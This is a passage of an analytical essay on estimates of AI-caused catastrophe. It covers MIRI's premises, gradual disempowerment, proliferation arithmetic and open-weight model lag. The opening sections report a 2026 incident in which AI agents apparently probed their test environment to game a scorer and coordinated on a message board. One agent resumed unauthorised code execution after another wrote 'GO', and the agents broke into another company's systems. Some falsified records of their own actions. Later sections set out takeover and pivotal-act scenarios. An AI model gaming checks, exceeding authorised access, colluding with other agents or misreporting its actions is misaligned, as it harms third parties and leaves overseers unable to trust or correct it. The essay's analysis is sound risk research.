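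None of this required malice. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. Agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found those answers. It wouldn't have, so attacking another company gained them nothing. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to find out how the scorer worked. On either account, they were pursuing a passing score by means nobody had intended.

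This fits MIRI's third premise rather well. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training reinforced these attempts. Unauthorised communication also became more common. Support for the second premise is more qualified. The agents were extremely persistent, but unlike Stockfish they were easily diverted from their original goals. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused, then carried on when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Their training had evidently given them some scruples, but their refusals didn't prevent the attack. When many agents can share what they find, the most reckless ones can use the others'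 findings to do harm.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and concludes that highly capable agents need stronger safeguards. When the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, its tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also says its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked, since OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation. Even a hundredfold reduction could be too small for the number of agents involved. If one agent in 100 would otherwise attack something, a test with 50,000 agents would still produce about five attackers, and a single agent started the message board at the centre of this incident.

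Wijk and colleagues draw narrower conclusions. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could redact what they published. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. This is a problem for any safety plan that relies on reading such records. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what these investigations would require, including being able to rerun the models, interview staff and remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

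Others have drawn bolder conclusions, some alarmed and some skeptical. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives one investigator's personal opinion that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Security expert Marcus Hutchins, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought OpenAI's first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Companies do have reasons to advertise the power of their models, but the outside investigators read the agents' messages themselves, and their account is at least as alarming as OpenAI's.

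### Why wrong goals could be lethal

The agents at OpenAI harmed a company's security but injured nobody. The fourth premise concerns a far more powerful system, and MIRI describes three ways such a system could kill people without hating them. It might take the land, water and energy they need. It might remove them as rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it might fail to protect them from the side effects of its industry, such as waste heat from factories that copy themselves until the Earth is too hot for life.

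In MIRI's view, such a system could do at least as much as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think at 10,000 times human speed. They would get through almost two centuries of thinking every week. Fighting them would be like an eleventh-century army fighting a modern one, and they would have no reason to reveal their strength before they could win.

Some optimists reply with the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. A surgeon who types quickly, for example, still hires a typist. They argue that an AI might therefore prefer trading with humans to killing them. MIRI answers that the law fails once one side gains more from taking what the other has than from trading. Once people had cars, they stopped "trading" with horses, and many horses were slaughtered for glue. This answers the economic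 point well, but millions of American horses survive, mostly because people like them. The example therefore also suggests that humans could benefit greatly from even a little affection from a more powerful AI.

The main difficulty is whether an AI would have any such affection. MIRI compares possible goals to lottery tickets, nearly all of which lose, because most states of the world that an AI could aim for contain no humans. But training on human writing and human approval selects goals that at least resemble human ones, though perhaps not closely enough, so this argument is not as decisive as it would be if developers picked goals at random. MIRI replies that an AI with only some of our values would sacrifice the rest to pursue those it had. For instance, an AI that cared only about human safety might keep everyone alive in comfortable confinement. Because that would be disempowerment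 rather than extinction, partial success in training could greatly reduce an estimate of extinction while leaving a broader P(doom) almost unchanged.

### One attempt or several

Engineers usually make technology safe by learning from its failures. MIRI's fifth premise is that this method won't work for superintelligence, because a catastrophic failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Tests on weaker systems can't fully replace this method. You learn little about whether a candidate would abuse great power by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching. A superintelligence that planned to seize control would behave well until it could succeed, so good behaviour in a test wouldn't distinguish it from an honest system.

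The premise is strongest if AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within weeks. A critic of *The Problem* on LessWrong objected that the essay leans on such fast progress, and asked what would follow if researchers had, say, three years to work with AI of nearly human ability. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* imagines 10,000 copies of the best researchers working at ten times normal speed. In a month they would do more than 8,000 researcher-years of work. But some research has to happen in sequence, and the copies would make only ten months of sequential progress in that time. The essay therefore also considers a pause of a year or so, which would allow about ten years of sequential progress.

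More time helps only if people use it. MIRI points out that if a cautious company recognises the danger and stops, a reckless one can still continue, and that shutting AI down will become more expensive as the economy comes to depend on it. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to safety work and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned training run of that type. But it had missed earlier signs for weeks, and its agents had entered another company's systems before it understood them. Developers can evidently learn from failures short of catastrophe, but they would need to learn faster if a system were hiding its intentions.

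### Extinction without hostile AI

AI could also cause extinction without any system trying to seize power. Gowers discusses an attempt by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to classify the ways AI might kill everyone, with example scenarios for each class. A classification is useful because it stops people from treating an objection to one route as an objection to all of them. The most common objection, that AI has no intentions, applies to only some routes, as the table shows for four that MIRI, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano have described.

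| Route to extinction | Who intends the deaths | Must AI have unintended goals? |
|---|---|---|
| AI removes humans as rivals | AI | Yes |
| AI's industry makes the Earth uninhabitable | Nobody | Yes |
| People use obedient AI to kill everyone | People | No |
| A war with AI-designed weapons gets out of hand | Nobody, or not on that scale | No |

Only the first route requires AI to aim at human deaths. Someone who is certain that AI will never have that aim can rule out the first route, but still has to estimate the other three. Better alignment would reduce the risk from the first two but could increase the risk from the third, since an obedient AI would be more useful to a murderer than an unreliable one.

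### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose control peacefully, with AI doing what its owners ask at every step. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described this route with Jan Kulveit and others in 2025 and called it "gradual disempowerment". They begin by observing that governments and companies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people can strike, refuse orders or take their skills elsewhere.

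Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly all of this work. Companies replace their staff with AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that did. Most tax then comes from AI businesses, so a government that neglects its citizens loses little revenue. Governments hand policing and administration to AI because the service improves. People can still vote, but they also get their news and political advice from AI systems, many of them run by the businesses whose power they might want to limit. Each change makes sense to whoever makes it, and there may be no single day on which people could have noticed that they were losing control.

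The best counter-argument is that people who own obedient AI can ask it to protect their interests. Voters could tax the new wealth and forbid governments to automate the army. Pensioners already live well in rich democracies without working, which suggests that income doesn't have to depend on economic usefulness. But politicians fear pensioners' votes, and the state still needs the taxes their children pay. States that live on oil revenue are a less reassuring comparison, since their rulers can often ignore public opinion. A law that slows automation in one country also gives its rivals an advantage, so citizens might have to choose between their own influence at home and their country's strength abroad.

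This argument is less certain than it can sound, because it requires people to keep making the same mistake for decades while they still have the power to stop. But it shows why solving alignment might not be enough. Someone who accepts it can have a high P(doom) and still expect researchers to solve the technical problem. Their estimate would cover disempowerment rather than extinction, unless people who had lost all influence later also lost the food and land they needed to survive.

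### What an estimate above 90% requires

If MIRI's estimate of "upward of 90%" rested only on the five premises, each would need a probability of about 98%, given the ones before it, for their product to exceed 90%. The table compares three imaginary readers.

| Premise | Doubtful about training | Sure about training | Sure about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI far beyond human ability | 99% | 99% | 99% |
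| It pursues long-term goals | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Its goals are badly wrong | 70% | 98% | 98% |
| It can and does kill everyone if nobody corrects it | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Extinction | 58% | 81% | 91% |

The second reader agrees with MIRI about training and thinks the other premises very likely, but still arrives at an estimate well below 90%. The first reader could reach 90% only by adding other routes to extinction, such as misuse or war. Those would have to cause extinction in about three quarters of the futures in which loss of control doesn't.

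The overall estimate also depends on MIRI's condition that governments don't respond aggressively. If the third reader thought there was a one in four chance of an effective ban, her overall estimate would fall from 91% to about 68%. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that humanity wouldn't solve alignment "or even try very hard". The political reaction of September 2026 is a reason to be a little less sure that humanity won't try very hard.

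The first two premises are the easiest to grant a probability near 98%. The last two are harder, because they depend on how quickly AI improves, how much it cares about people and how well people respond to warnings. The third is the hardest, and it can account for most of the disagreement by itself. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* concludes that the arguments are compatible with any probability of AI takeover between 10% and 90%. A reader who shared the third reader's other figures could cover that whole range for extinction by changing the probability of the third premise from 11% to 97%. She would reach Irving's estimate of 50% by setting it at about 54%.

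## The argument that proliferation makes catastrophe likely

A reader who expects training to give AI roughly the goals its developers intended will reject MIRI's estimate. She may still have a high P(doom), because the first developers of superintelligence won't be the last. The argument from proliferation is about everyone who comes after them, and it has four premises:

1. Some AI capability will let a single actor cause a global catastrophe.
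2. That capability will spread to many actors.
3. At least one of them will be malicious, reckless or unable to control it.
4. Nobody will stop the attack or accident that results.

An actor here can be a government, a company, a cult or one person. If all four premises are true, a global catastrophe follows, but it may not be an existential one. Anyone who uses the argument to support a P(doom) estimate must therefore also show that the damage would be permanent.

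The premise that the capability will spread needs evidence about, for example, how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders and how well companies guard their models. The premise about whether anyone could stop the result needs separate evidence about the state of vaccines, software security and policing. The other two premises, about what one actor could do and whether someone would do it, are easier to test by reasoning and by looking at what people have already tried.

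### Whether one actor could do so much

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, applies the argument to all technology. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Some people would have used one, the police could not have watched everyone closely enough to stop them, and no world authority could have organised a common defence. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some invention will make devastation extremely likely unless those conditions change. He thinks nobody should be confident that the urn has no black ball, though he doesn't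 claim that it definitely has one. His "devastation" also includes outcomes far short of extinction, such as the death of 15% of the world's population.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls such inventions "recipes for ruin". A recipe for ruin does catastrophic damage and is simple and cheap enough for a small group with typical education and resources to follow. Nielsen says nobody knows of one today, but his candidates include easily made nuclear weapons, antimatter bombs, machines that copy themselves and engineered pathogens. He expects people to discover one eventually if institutions stay as they are, and sooner with superintelligence. He thinks it matters little whether the AI is obedient, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence working for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that wanted to kill nearly everyone, could do as much harm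 as one that had escaped.

Nielsen uses Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer in the Second World War, to show how badly experts can misjudge what is possible. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, yet he said the atomic bomb would never go off. His doubt was reasonable given what he knew. A person who had never heard of nuclear fission would find it absurd that two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city when brought together.

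Leahy's mistake is a good reason not to treat "I can't think of a way" as evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence that a recipe for ruin exists. The atomic bomb isn't one, because making the fissile metal takes an industrial effort that only states have managed. Nature has also turned out to be safer than some scientists feared. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that it couldn't.

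Nielsen gives three reasons why his side can't easily produce a better argument. If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing description would lead people to block the route. And people who think of a plausible route have reason to keep it to themselves. All this is true, but it would be equally true if no such route existed, so it explains why evidence is missing but isn't evidence that a route exists.

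Biology comes closest to providing evidence. Researchers accidentally made mousepox much deadlier, and later work produced strains that killed nearly all infected mice, even vaccinated ones. Nielsen mentions the concern that a similar change to smallpox could make it as lethal in humans. To end civilisation, a pathogen would also have to spread widely before anyone responded, and reach people on islands and in bunkers. So it is much more plausible that one small group could someday kill hundreds of millions of people than that it could kill everyone.

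How much harm a recipe can do also depends on the world it appears in. A virus that devastates one population may do nothing to an immune one. Intercontinental missiles are less dangerous if a working missile shield is invented first. Nielsen therefore thinks the danger depends partly on the order in which people invent things. He calls a recipe "dominant" only if it would be extremely hard to defend against whatever the order, and he finds some kind of self-replicating machine a plausible example.

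AI complicates this because the defenders will have it too. A commenter on *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022) objected that even if anybody could train an AGI at home, it wouldn't follow that anybody could destroy the world from home, because stronger AI could protect people against weaker AI. Whether that protection works depends on the kind of danger. If an AI is dangerous only when it can outwit its opponents, as in a war, last year's model is fairly safe in anyone's hands once governments have this year's. But if it is dangerous because it can design a particular virus, it remains just as dangerous when better models appear. The newest model might design a vaccine, but someone would still have to manufacture it and vaccinate people.

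### Yudkowsky and Byrnes on uncontrolled AI

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, the catastrophe comes from an AI that its own builders can't control, so it doesn't require an easily made weapon or anyone who intends harm. Yudkowsky (2022) writes in *AGI Ruin* that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. He argues that chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power can build AGI. If the leaders all hold back, they only delay this. Preventing it would require stopping progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

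He uses this point against people who propose to build only weak, safe systems. He says a sponge is safe too, but building one doesn't stop a competitor, such as Facebook's AI research group, from destroying the world six months later. He argues that the first developer to build a controllable AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks a pivotal act would take only slightly less power. An AI with that much power would be deadly if its developers had made a mistake in aligning it.

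In *AGI Ruin*, proliferation mainly creates a deadline. It forces a careful developer to do something very dangerous before it is ready, and five rivals are enough to create that pressure. Yudkowsky does not derive the two years or the five rivals. He also assumes that most of the rivals would fail, because he believes alignment is extremely difficult. If alignment turned out to be easy, latecomers could copy the solution along with the capability. *Success without dignity* describes such a future, in which aligning AI of roughly human ability is cheap and safe systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones. The low cost matters because a reckless company will skip a safety method that doubles its expenses, but has little reason to skip one that is nearly free and makes its product more reliable.

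In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) doubts that good AGIs could protect the world from bad ones. He argues that attack is often easier than defence and that people won't trust their own AGIs enough to let them act freely. An out-of-control AGI could also steal, lie and start wars or pandemics, and it would not need to get people with different beliefs to agree on a plan. An AGI defending a country's electricity supply, by contrast, would have to keep the lights on, obey the law and wait for permission.

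Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity, international cooperation and preparation for disasters are unlikely to be enough. That leaves drastic options, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on a friendly AGI that its makers can no longer correct. The second option would protect people from other AIs by giving one AI control, which some people would count as doom.

### Herd on obedient AI

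*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (Herd, 2024) assumes that alignment is solved, which Yudkowsky thinks is unlikely. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because this is easier to achieve than giving them good values and partly because the people in charge of AI projects like power. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI's owner won't have technology powerful enough to simply disable every rival. The owner would have to sabotage rivals' software and then monitor the whole world, and may well not dare to try, because this might fail or start a nuclear war.

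More and more people would then own AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement. Herd asks how long it would be before one owner told an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. The AGI could build factories underground, or far from Earth if necessary, and use them to develop better weapons. He expects whoever attacks first to win, and compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a growing number of players and only one round. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody did.

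The comparison doesn't quite fit most owners. An owner who would rather live in peace than rule over ruins does best by cooperating if everyone else does, and would attack only out of fear that another owner was about to. Inspections and treaties can reduce that fear. An owner who would rather rule does best by attacking. Herd's scenario therefore depends heavily on at least one owner having that preference, or on the others suspecting that one does.

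A reader found a tension in the argument. Defeating everyone and keeping them from building new AI is what a pivotal act would involve, so if that is too difficult, the first to attack shouldn't be able to win either. Herd agreed that both require the same capabilities, but argued that the wrong person would use them. A decent owner hesitates to risk mass destruction while a vicious one orders the attack, so the winner tends to be the worst of them. This seems a good answer, as long as decent owners still hesitate once they understand the danger.

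After two days of discussion, Herd decided that they wouldn't. He still thought none of the readers' proposals for living with many AGIs would work. But he now thought the danger was so obvious that the first group to control an AGI would probably try to stop others from getting one, even at some risk. He thought humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments, as it has survived with nine nuclear powers, but not indefinitely unless the AIs invented new ways to cooperate. He hoped for a worldwide moratorium that the first owners would enforce with little violence while sharing the benefits of their AI. They could then work out how to give an AI good values and hand over control to it.

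So Herd came to doubt that the capability would spread very far, but still thought it would be disastrous if it did. In the revised argument, part of the danger comes earlier, when a government or company tries to prevent the spread by force.

Herd points out that Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Byrnes fears that misaligned AGIs would attack early and viciously, perhaps by starting a nuclear war. Herd finds this less likely because he expects developers to succeed in making AGIs obedient. A government that believed Byrnes would concentrate on whether each developer could control its system, while one that believed Herd would worry more about who was giving the orders.

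### Whether someone would misuse it or lose control

If enough people owned a dangerous AI, it is hard to deny that one of them would do something terrible, since some people have already tried. Aum Shinrikyo had the motive in the 1980s and 1990s but couldn't get the weapons. It is less clear how common such people are among potential owners.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, guesses in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that between 1% and 10% of AI developers would accept human extinction for the sake of some other goal. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. If each owner independently had a 1% chance of accepting extinction, the chance that at least one did would be 3% with three owners, 63% with 100, and 95% with 300.

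These percentages probably exaggerate the danger from malice. Critch's colleagues are not a random sample, and it is easy to say in conversation that machines deserve to inherit the Earth. Someone who would accept extinction may not try to cause it. If a company or government owns the capability, an employee who wants to end the world usually needs help from others who don't. The estimate applies best if individuals can own the capability outright, as they could if someone published a sufficiently powerful model.

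But premise 3 doesn't require malice. In *Stages of Survival*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks how humanity could keep every AGI under control once many people had one. He thinks some people would choose to let theirs go, as people had already campaigned to "free" Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot. Others might loosen their control for a competitive advantage, for fun or by mistake. Mowshowitz doubts that any ordinary punishment would deter all of them. He concludes that keeping every AGI under control would require making it impossible for most owners to free theirs, which he thinks would be very difficult.

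Incompetence may be the most likely failure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI didn't notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, even though it had far more money and expertise than most future owners would have. A later owner might have the same model and no security team, though it might also be able to learn from years of other people's mistakes, which OpenAI couldn't.

Premise 3 is therefore close to certain if thousands of people own a capability, and quite uncertain if three governments do. Who the actors are can matter more than their number, because the first few are not a random sample either. They might be unusually careful, or they might have come first by cutting corners.

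### How small risks accumulate

Suppose each of *N* actors has the same probability, *q*, of causing a catastrophe in any year. It avoids one that year with probability 1 − *q*. If the risks are independent and don't change, the probability that all *N* actors avoid one for *T* years is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *NT* times. The probability of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*NT*)

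If each actor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, three actors together have a 6% chance of causing one over 20 years. A hundred actors have an 86% chance, although each is no more dangerous than each of the three. The table gives the results for different annual risks over the same period.

| Annual risk per actor | 3 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 2% | 18% |
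| 0.1% | 6% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 45% | 87% | Almost 100% |

Making each actor ten times safer has almost the same effect as having a tenth as many actors. A defence that stopped nine out of ten catastrophes would have the same effect, because *q* is the chance that an actor causes a catastrophe that nobody prevents. An estimate of *q* therefore already includes the fourth premise, and multiplying by it again would count it twice.

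Nobody has measured *q*, and 0.1% is only an example. The 86% also depends on all 100 actors having the capability from the first day. If their number instead rose steadily from three in the first year to 100 in the twentieth, the probability would fall to 64%.

The assumption that *q* never changes makes more difference. Under a constant risk, however small, catastrophe becomes practically certain over a long enough time. But suppose each actor's yearly risk starts at 0.1% and falls by a fifth every year as safety methods improve. A hundred actors then have a 39% chance of causing a catastrophe in 20 years, and the chance stays at about 39% even if they continue forever, because the later risks are so small. Whether catastrophe becomes practically certain therefore depends on whether the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough.

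People may also learn suddenly, from a disaster. Suppose that for every global catastrophe there would be nine smaller disasters with the same causes, and that the first smaller one leads governments to cut every actor's risk to a tenth of what it was. The 86% then falls to 26% if the new controls take effect at once, or 29% if they take effect at the end of the year. Part of the remaining risk comes from the one-in-ten chance that the first disaster is the global one.

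For a given average risk, correlation between actors makes it less likely that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, because their failures are concentrated in the same futures. Suppose AI is either easy to control, in which case nobody causes a catastrophe, or hard to control, in which case each actor has a 0.2% risk every year. If we think the two are equally likely, the average risk is still 0.1%. But with 100 actors, the overall probability is now 49%, because the chance of catastrophe is 98% in the hard case and zero in the easy case. Adding more actors can never raise it above 50%. Correlation has the opposite effect on safeguards, since a shared weakness makes it more likely that all of them fail.

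| Assumption, with a risk that averages or begins at 0.1% a year | 3 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and independent | 6% | 86% |
| Falls by a fifth every year | 1.5% | 39% |
| Falls to a tenth after the first smaller disaster | 5% | 26–29% |
| AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control | 6% | 49% |

Correlation also means that people can learn from years without a catastrophe. If 100 actors caused no catastrophe for five years, the probability that AI is hard to control should drop from 50% to 27%. In the constant model, the same five years would not change any estimate, because *q* is assumed to be known.

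A group with a low average risk can also include one very dangerous actor. Suppose 99 actors each have a 0.001% annual risk of causing a catastrophe and the last has a 10% risk. The average is again about 0.1%, but the chance of catastrophe over 20 years is 88%. If the dangerous actor never gets the capability, the chance falls to 2%. Halving the number of careful actors instead would barely change the 88%. Measures against proliferation may therefore help a great deal even if some actors get around them, provided they stop the most dangerous ones, but they would be nearly useless if they stopped only actors who obey the law.

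### Adding later risk to the risk from the first systems

The 86% supposes that the capability exists and has spread to 100 actors. Someone who gave a 50% chance that it will ever exist, and a 70% chance that it would spread that widely if it did, would multiply 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.86 and get a probability of about 30%. (Strictly, she should add a little for futures in which it spreads less.)

If she also thinks the first powerful systems have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, her total is 10% + 0.9 × 30%, or 37%. She multiplies the 30% by 0.9 because later actors can cause a catastrophe only if humanity survives the first systems, which is 90% likely. The total is a P(doom) only if both figures refer to existential catastrophes and the 30% is her estimate for futures in which the first systems turned out to be safe. She might want to lower the 30%, since the first systems' safety would be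 some evidence that later ones will be safe too.

Proliferation adds most to the estimates of people who are fairly optimistic about the first systems. A 30% risk from later systems adds 27 percentage points to an estimate of 10% but only three points to an estimate of 90%.

### Critch on AI systems that are safe one at a time

Critch's P(doom) also has two stages, but the danger in his later stage is different. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he told stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single person or machine is the cause. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies AI risks by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are united and whether they act deliberately. It lists unexpected interactions among many AI systems separately from deliberate misuse.

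Critch (2023), in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, put the chance of extinction from one out-of-control AI at 15–25%, and from interactions among individually "safe" AGIs at about 50%. By "safe" he meant that they obey their creators and users. He expected people to lose control of the world economy gradually after such systems arrived, and to die from some mixture of pollution, exhausted resources and war. A factory's AI might obey its owner, for example, while competition makes it ruinous for the owner to spend anything on clean air. Critch's scenario is close to the gradual disempowerment that Duvenaud and Kulveit describe, except that he expected it to end in extinction.

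By October 2024, Critch had raised the first figure to 35% and kept the second at 50%, for a total of 85%. He expected most of the first risk to fall before 2030 and most of the second between 2030 and 2040. He told a reader that the second figure counts extinction only if loss of control hasn't already caused it. The 50% is therefore a share of all futures and can be added to the 35%. If humanity survives the first risk, his figures imply about a 77% chance of extinction from the second (50 divided by 65). Treating the 50% as a conditional probability would wrongly give a total of 67.5%.

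In this second stage, Critch expects the people who would accept extinction to tolerate and profit from an economy that no longer serves humans, and to grow more powerful as it develops. But none of them has to release a virus or order an attack. Unlike in the accumulation formula, where a catastrophe happens when one actor fails, every actor in Critch's scenario can have a *q* of zero and their competition with one another still does the damage. Removing the single most dangerous owner would therefore barely help. Critch wants worldwide agreement to keep industries such as healthcare, farming and education serving people, which is partly why he went into healthcare.

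An obvious reply is that owners with obedient, brilliant AI could ask it to negotiate limits on pollution and war that would leave everyone better off. Critch's figure gives this little chance of success. Negotiation might well fail if some owners don't want a deal, or if the AIs are much better at engineering than at diplomacy. But 77% is a very high estimate for a process that would take years, be plainly visible and threaten the owners' own lives.

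### Whose estimates rest on proliferation

Yudkowsky has explicitly linked his pessimism to proliferation. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world, and that his gloom is about what happens once the technology has "propagated further than that". But *AGI Ruin* gives many reasons to think that these leaders' own systems would also be unsafe, so he could probably keep most of his very high estimate without the argument from proliferation.

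Herd makes the connection even more directly but gives no number, calling the scenario "frighteningly likely". Critch assigns well over half of his 85% to a world with many AI systems, but mostly because of competition, not because a dangerous capability reaches the wrong person. Bengio's 20% included misuse by people, but misuse doesn't require proliferation, because a single government that owned the only superintelligence could use it to enslave everyone else.

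For most other people, the number alone isn't enough to tell which danger they fear. Scribner lists Elon Musk at around 20% and Dario Amodei at 10–25%, and either figure could come from fear of the first systems, of terrorists, of dictators or of all three. In his reply to Coxon, quoted in Fortune, Hubinger went straight from his figure to Anthropic's lack of an alignment plan, which suggests he was thinking about losing control of AI, perhaps in the first company to build it. The reply isn't evidence that he expects proliferation to cause a catastrophe or that he has ruled it out. An interviewer could find out by also asking how likely a catastrophe would be if the first developers kept their systems under control.

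## Whether the spread of dangerous AI can be prevented

If the first developers keep their systems under control, the remaining risk depends heavily on how many others get the same capability. At the 0.1% annual risk per owner used earlier, three owners have a 6% chance between them of causing a catastrophe within 20 years, and a hundred owners have an 86% chance. A capability can reach new owners by at least five routes.

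| Route | Where someone could stop it | Why that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | The developer's decision to publish, or a law against it | Developers in other countries can still publish, and nobody can recall a download |
| Theft of weights | The developer's computers and staff | A thief has to succeed only once and may be an employee |
| Training on another model's outputs | The accounts through which customers use the model | Copying looks much like ordinary use |
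| Publication or movement of ideas | Decisions about publishing and hiring | Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs |
| Independent development | The supply of AI chips | The same ability takes less computing power every year |

### Copying a finished model

Open-weight release is the hardest form of proliferation to prevent by persuasion, because the model's owner often gains from it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. It still planned to publish the model's weights (its parameters) that month. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other organisations could then run K3 on their own machines, spreading it much further than Moonshot could alone. A chip shortage may therefore give a company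 another reason to publish its weights, which is a problem for anyone restricting chips to prevent proliferation.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer enforce its safeguards. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Governments could ban such releases. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban on American releases would have changed little at first, since the most capable open-weight models come from China.

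A model's weights can also spread through theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it is fairly easy to fix known faults in a developer's computers, but much harder to guard against insiders without slowing everyone's work. In the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained control of part of its research infrastructure, which suggests that a company may also have to protect the weights from the model itself.

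A competitor can copy some of a model's ability without having its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, which developers call distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that summarises reporting by The Information, says that Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation far more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers believe that the companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. In October, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that the American lead, then about three to six months, could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. The estimate comes second-hand from an internal discussion, but the researchers have good reason to know how much they rely on American models.

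### Ideas

Ideas are harder to keep secret than files. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall. Szilard later urged other physicists to keep their results on fission secret, but a group in Paris published anyway.

AI companies can keep their training methods out of journals, but they can't easily stop researchers from moving to a competitor. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Competitors also learn from every successful release that the achievement is possible, so they don't have to wonder whether to try.

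### How far behind open-weight models are

The record of open-weight models shows how quickly all these routes work in combination. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open-weight model came out. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were between two and six months behind at release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

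Other estimates of the general lag are similar. The research group Epoch AI calculated an average of four months for January to May 2026, and Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag in hacking seems to be longer. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

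The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. The undated *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be a better guide to the lag on unfamiliar work.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Date | Lag in months |
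|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 |
| General ability | Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 |
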